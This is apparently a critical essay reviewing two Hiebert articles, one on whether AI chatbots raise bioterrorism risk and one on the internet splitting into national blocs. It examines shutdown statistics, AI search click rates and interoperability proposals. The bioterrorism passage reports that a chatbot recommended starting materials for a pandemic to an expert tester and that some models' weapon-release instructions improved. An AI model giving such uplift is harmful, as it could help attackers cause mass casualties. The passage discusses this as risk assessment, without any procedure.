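In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, which CIGI circulated on 30 June 2025, Hiebert argues that chatbots are lowering the barriers to a biological attack while governments are distracted by great-power competition.

Hiebert opens with Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector who took a box of easily available ingredients to a White House briefing in early 2023. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had recommended them as a starting point for a pandemic. Hiebert concludes that anyone with an internet connection can now "conceivably" create a weapon of mass destruction. This goes too far, even with the hedge. Casagrande is an expert, and he showed that he could obtain advice and materials, which is a long way from making a working weapon. Hiebert himself later quotes the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which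 found that terrorists had tried biological attacks with little success because the work is so complex.

Hiebert is fair about the evidence on chatbots. A team that OpenAI assembled found that GPT-4 gave users only a marginal advantage over ordinary internet searches. Hiebert contrasts this with the International AI Safety Report, which found that some models' instructions for releasing lethal substances improved by 80 per cent in 2024. The report's finding deserves more weight today because GPT-4 is several generations old. But that finding measures the quality of written instructions, and an attacker also needs skill, equipment and time.

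The rest of the article, its more distinctive part, is closer to political risk analysis. Hiebert says the Trump administration has gutted the US AI Safety Institute, that the FBI and CIA have lost experienced staff, and that allies have grown wary of sharing intelligence with Washington. To illustrate the danger of distraction, he cites the Islamic State's attack on a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, which killed 139 people after Russia had dismissed foreign warnings. The same agencies would have to catch a biological plot, though this attack was not biological.

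Hiebert left out two developments that would have supported his argument. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, an unsigned wiki page, reports that Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, citing concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that OpenAI said in June it expected its next models to reach its "high" risk classification. These precautions don't prove that a chatbot has helped anyone build a weapon, but they suggest that the developers no longer found the GPT-4 result very reassuring.

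Later assessments mostly agree with him on the direction of the risk. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, an August 2025 policy report from CSIS, another Washington think tank, predicts that the barriers, already falling, will fall faster. How much this matters depends on whom the tools help most, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). Helping complete novices would enormously enlarge the pool of possible attackers, while trained biologists are far fewer but already much closer to being able to carry out an attack. Hiebert moves between lone extremists and organised groups without separating these cases, and he never estimates the risk his title asks about. The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, reprinted the piece in July 2025 under a title that drops the question, *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*.

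His focus on AI regulation also leaves out other sources of risk. He laments the veto of a California AI safety bill and a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, but the think tank he quotes attributed the growing danger mostly to advances in genetics and synthetic biology and to "cloud labs", automated facilities that run experiments for remote clients. *AI and Biorisk*, a 2023 explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, had warned that attention to AI alone may distract from basic weaknesses in biosecurity. Closer oversight of laboratories and earlier detection of outbreaks would help just as much whether or not an attacker had used a chatbot.

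## The 2026 article on the division of the internet

In *The Splinternet Has Arrived*, Hiebert (2026) argues that the internet is becoming a "splinternet", divided into separate networks or blocs with different rules, controls and technical systems, and that this will make it harder for countries to cooperate. OpenCanada published the article on 1 June 2026. After worrying in his 2024 essay about voters who give up on politics, Hiebert worries here about whole countries that no longer see the same information.

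He opens with President Bill Clinton, who joked in March 2000 that China's attempt to censor the internet was like nailing Jell-O to a wall. China managed it anyway. (Hiebert calls this a White House speech, but Clinton was speaking at Johns Hopkins University, according to *Infrastructural power*, an article on state control of the internet.)

### Networks that users choose

Hiebert credits the word "splinternet" to Clyde Wayne Crews, who proposed the idea in Forbes in 2001 while working at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In the Cato Institute's *One Internet Not Enough*, Crews blamed the political fights of the time over privacy, spam, copyright and taxes on the internet having no owner, which left governments to settle every dispute. He wanted private companies to build more internets, each with its own rules, which users would accept by contract.

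A family could join a network without pornography, for example, and banks and hospitals could keep confidential records on a network separate from the ordinary internet. People who disliked tracking could pay for a network that banned it, while others used a free one with advertising. One person might use several. Crews thought the hardware would be easy to set up but that getting enough people to join would be "a horrendous marketing and money problem".

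Hiebert describes Crews's plan as a market in which demand would shape supply. That is accurate, but he leaves out that Crews mainly wanted to escape regulation. The division Hiebert sees has three causes: tighter control by authoritarian governments, rising protectionism, and technology companies that have become powerful in their own right. The biggest difference from Crews's plan is that users have much less say. Crews's customers could have left a network they disliked, which Russians and Iranians mostly can't do.

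### Russia and Iran

Hiebert reports that Moscow blocked WhatsApp and Telegram early in 2026 to push people towards Max, a state-backed app that combines messaging with other services. Max is unencrypted and comes installed on new smartphones in Russia. People use whichever messaging service their friends use, so once the popular foreign apps stop working, each person who moves to Max gives others a reason to follow. Whoever runs Max can then read its users' messages.

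Russia also temporarily shuts down internet access, citing wartime security. Hiebert treats this explanation as a pretext, and some evidence supports him. In 2025 the Russian government imposed hundreds to thousands of disruptions across nearly every region, according to *KeepItOn internet shutdowns 2025*, a report from the digital rights group Access Now. Officials mostly said they were countering drone attacks, but drones don't strictly need mobile internet, and many of the disruptions were in areas without attacks.

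Iran went further, falling into a near-total blackout on 8 January 2026 during widespread protests, as TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world's population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) reported. Hiebert says the crackdown gave the government cover to advance its longstanding National Information Network project, a domestic network with a few basic apps, government pages, and services such as banking and health care. He quotes a CBC report that many Iranians learned of the scale of the January massacres only weeks later.

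Cutting off the whole internet disrupts banks and clinics, so the government has a strong reason to restore it. If a domestic network keeps those services running, the government can block foreign sites for much longer.

Hiebert introduces the two cases as governments "replacing the internet altogether". This fits Iran during the blackout but not Russia, where the Max app replaces other apps. Even Iran began restoring some access in late May, while a senior official said the country had imported Chinese technology to improve its censorship. Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy researcher at the Atlantic Council whom Hiebert also quotes, has a better description. In *How the Internet Can Survive an Era of Rivalry and Fragmentation*, Komaitis (2026) argues that fully isolated national networks are unlikely because the incentives to stay connected are too strong. He worries more about "managed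 closure", in which a country stays connected but its government sets conditions on who can reach what.

### What the shutdown figures count

Hiebert writes that at least 85 countries have used internet shutdowns for social control. The number probably comes from Surfshark's *Internet shutdown tracker*, which listed 84 countries in August 2025. Surfshark, which sells virtual private networks, counts any country that has restricted access since 2015, even if it blocked only one social media app. Only 58 countries had disrupted the network connection itself, according to Surfshark's *Where have network connection disruptions occurred?*.

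Shutdowns are also a poor measure of how divided the internet is. Surfshark finds no evidence that China has cut network connections for censorship, but Hiebert cites the American watchdog Freedom House, which considers China the most repressive country online. China filters the internet all the time, so it doesn't need to shut it down. Some governments cut access for reasons that have little to do with unrest. Mitchell reports in *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* that the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, recorded 59 shutdowns in 2025 meant to stop cheating in exams.

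Hiebert reports at least 166 government blackouts in India, lasting nearly six days on average. The period this figure covers is unclear, and other counts are far higher. The Indian group SFLC.in recorded 848 between 2012 and 2024, according to Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025), and Access Now counted 65 in 2025 alone.

The average length is doubtful too. *Let The Net Work 2.0*, a report on Indian shutdowns, lists 156 in 2023 and 2024 with a total of 10,222 hours, or a little under three days each. But according to Access Now's *#KeepItOn report*, over 41 per cent of India's shutdowns in 2023 lasted five days or more, so a six-day average is possible under other counting rules. For example, the state government of Manipur kept the internet off for 212 days in 2023 through 44 separate orders, which could be counted as one shutdown or as 44.

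Most Indian shutdowns are regional, often covering a single district. They can do serious harm, but when the connection returns, people rejoin the same internet as before. The Indian figures therefore support Hiebert's claim that democracies restrict access too, but provide little evidence about rival blocs.

### Where AI comes in

Hiebert's argument about AI begins with countries that adopt Chinese or American systems. Beijing offers poorer countries hardware, software, training and financing through its Digital Silk Road programme. Governments that already have Chinese networks can easily add free Chinese AI models, which Hiebert says had overtaken American open-source models in global popularity by late 2025. Washington's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes American companies abroad. Hiebert quotes Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and her colleagues, who objected that the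 plan treats even allies as markets to capture.

Hiebert says countries are getting "locked into" Chinese technology, but this is truer of the networks than of the models. Replacing a national phone network is slow and expensive, while a government can run a downloaded open model on its own computers and switch to another later. Komaitis recommends open-source software as a way to avoid depending on a single supplier.

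America's allies want to rely less on American suppliers because they fear economic coercion and the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that keeps servers owned or run by American companies under US authority, even abroad. Hiebert and Martínez had raised a similar worry about the UN's suppliers in 2025. A group of large European companies is promoting EuroStack, a plan for European cloud computing, AI and online platforms. Such projects aim for digital sovereignty, roughly a state's control over the data, platforms and infrastructure its people depend on. Hiebert calls the concept ill-defined and technically daunting.

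Money is a large part of the difficulty. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and no coalition of middle powers could come close. Geist (2026) adds that Canada could be locked out of the most capable AI models, a risk Hiebert doesn't discuss. A country with its own data centres would be safer from foreign courts but would still need access to a model to run there. Donahoe and Komaitis, in *Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards*, offer a more modest goal, the ability to "choose, adapt, and exit".

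The last part of the argument is about individual users. When Google or a chatbot answers a question directly, people have less reason to visit the sites the answer came from. Hiebert writes that this is slowing ordinary web traffic "to a crawl" and supports the claim with two figures.

### Who clicks

According to Hiebert, the Pew Research Center found that only 1 per cent of users click on links cited in Google's AI overviews, but Pew's figure is a percentage of visits. For *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 per cent of their visits to pages with an AI summary.

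Pew's data included 12,593 searches with an AI summary, made by about 520 people, so a 1 per cent click rate is roughly 126 clicks. If each click came from a different person, about a quarter of the people clicked at least once that month. The true share is probably lower, since some people click more than others, but it could still be well above 1 per cent.

More usefully, Pew found that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits with a summary and 15 per cent of visits without one. The summaries may not have caused the whole gap, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions, and people might click less after those searches anyway.

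Hiebert's other figure is that 99.63 per cent of users don't click on external links in chatbot conversations, which he attributes to the analytics firm TollBit. It appears to be 100 minus the 0.37 per cent in TollBit's *State of the Bots*, a report on the last quarter of 2024. TollBit divided 605,179 visits from AI applications by 163 million "real-time scrapes", in which a bot fetches a page to answer someone's question. If a chatbot fetches five pages for one answer and the user opens one of them, TollBit's rate is 20 per cent, even though the user clicked.

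The 0.37 per cent also combines chatbots with AI search engines, and the rate for chatbots alone was 0.33 per cent. TollBit considers its rates upper limits, because some bots hide their identity and an application may show a page to several users after fetching it once. TollBit also sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access, so it benefits if publishers believe that AI sends them few readers.

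Later data suggest that clicks from AI tools are still rare. TollBit's rate fell to 0.27 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. But human visits to the sites TollBit tracks rose by 1 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 and fell by 5 per cent in the fourth, so traffic declined but did not slow to a crawl. Some evidence points the other way. For searches with AI overviews, the share that ended without a click dropped from over 45 per cent in January 2025 to 38 per cent in October, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*.

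Fewer clicks hurt publishers but don't necessarily divide the public. Pew found that Google's summaries and its ordinary results most often cited the same three sites, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit. Two people who read the same summary and click nothing may share more facts than two who visit different websites. To connect summaries to rival blocs, Hiebert would need evidence that AI systems give people in different countries different answers. He comes closer when he quotes Francesca Musiani, a research director at France's National Center for Scientific Research, who says companies are adapting their products to regional political demands, but he gives no example involving AI.

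### The feared result and Komaitis's remedy

Most of the article's specific predictions come from the experts. Musiani expects higher costs for companies that must follow incompatible privacy rules, and trouble for climate research, public health monitoring and AI safety, which all depend on countries sharing data. Komaitis predicts a vicious circle in which countries seek safety in their own "digital islands" and thereby make the world less stable. Hiebert himself fears that the global public sphere will fragment and people in different countries will find it harder to agree on facts. His best evidence for this is Iran's blackout.

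The views of Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project, another expert Hiebert cites, partly contradict the article's title. Mueller thinks governments' attempts to fit the internet inside national borders "can never work", though they cause destructive power struggles. He also points out that the Domain Name System, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, has remained global, as have the registries that hand out those numbers. The division Hiebert describes is mostly in what people can see and which companies serve them, rather than in this shared technical core.

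Hiebert reports Komaitis's proposed remedy, a coalition of willing middle powers that would make interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, the default in their digital systems. Other countries could join later. Members would protect shared resources such as the Internet Archive and the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose volunteers write technical standards. They would also run joint audits and set up common test environments for AI.

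The idea suited the political mood. In a Davos speech in January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had called on democratic middle powers to work together, as Emerson (2026) discusses in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*. But in July Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, argued that these countries have no coherent basis for alignment, according to the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*. Komaitis's plan may be less vulnerable to this objection than most, because countries can agree on a technical standard without agreeing on much else, and the plan costs far less than building a rival to American AI. But it would do little for Iranians or Russians, whose governments are restricting access on purpose.

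Hiebert says that saving the open internet means building on its strengths "in apolitical ways". Komaitis would probably disagree. He writes in his 30 March article that interoperability is not neutral and that defending it is "all political", because whoever sets the standards decides who can take part on equal terms.

### Haggart's objection

Three years earlier, Blayne Haggart (2023), a political scientist at Brock University in Ontario, had argued in *Don't fear the splinternet* that fears of a splinternet were overblown. He was answering the legal scholar Mark Lemley, among others. Lemley (2021) had warned in *The Splinternet* that national regulation was helping to break up the internet, and that European rules might push Europeans onto separate services.

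Haggart replies that people who defend the "global" internet are often defending one set of rules, under which a few American and Chinese companies operate almost everywhere with little local control. Democracies disagree about hate speech, privacy and culture, so he thinks their laws should differ too. He compares the internet to banking, a global industry in which each country still regulates its own banks. Canada's rules favour stability over innovation, and Haggart credits them with helping the country through the 2008 financial crisis, which began under laxer American rules. Different rules can stop one country's mistakes from spreading. He wants an "interoperable patchwork" of national rules, with minimal shared terms among like-minded countries.

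Haggart and Hiebert disagree less than their titles suggest. Haggart calls China's and Russia's controls authoritarian, and his patchwork needs the same interoperability that Komaitis wants. They disagree about what democracies do. Hiebert lists protectionism and digital sovereignty alongside censorship among the forces breaking up the internet, and Musiani counts incompatible privacy rules as a drawback. Haggart sees such differences as part of self-government and thinks companies can bear the cost of complying with different rules. He would also reject the idea that maximum openness is apolitical.

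Haggart makes the stronger case about laws that change how a company behaves but leave people free to use its services. A European privacy law doesn't keep Europeans from reading foreign news, so it isn't a milder version of Iran's network. His banking comparison is weaker when a law stops information from crossing a border. Canada can regulate its banks cautiously with little effect on anyone else, but if it barred its hospitals from sharing outbreak data, researchers elsewhere might miss the start of an epidemic. Haggart's patchwork would need an exception for such data, and his minimal shared terms could include one, although he doesn't propose it.
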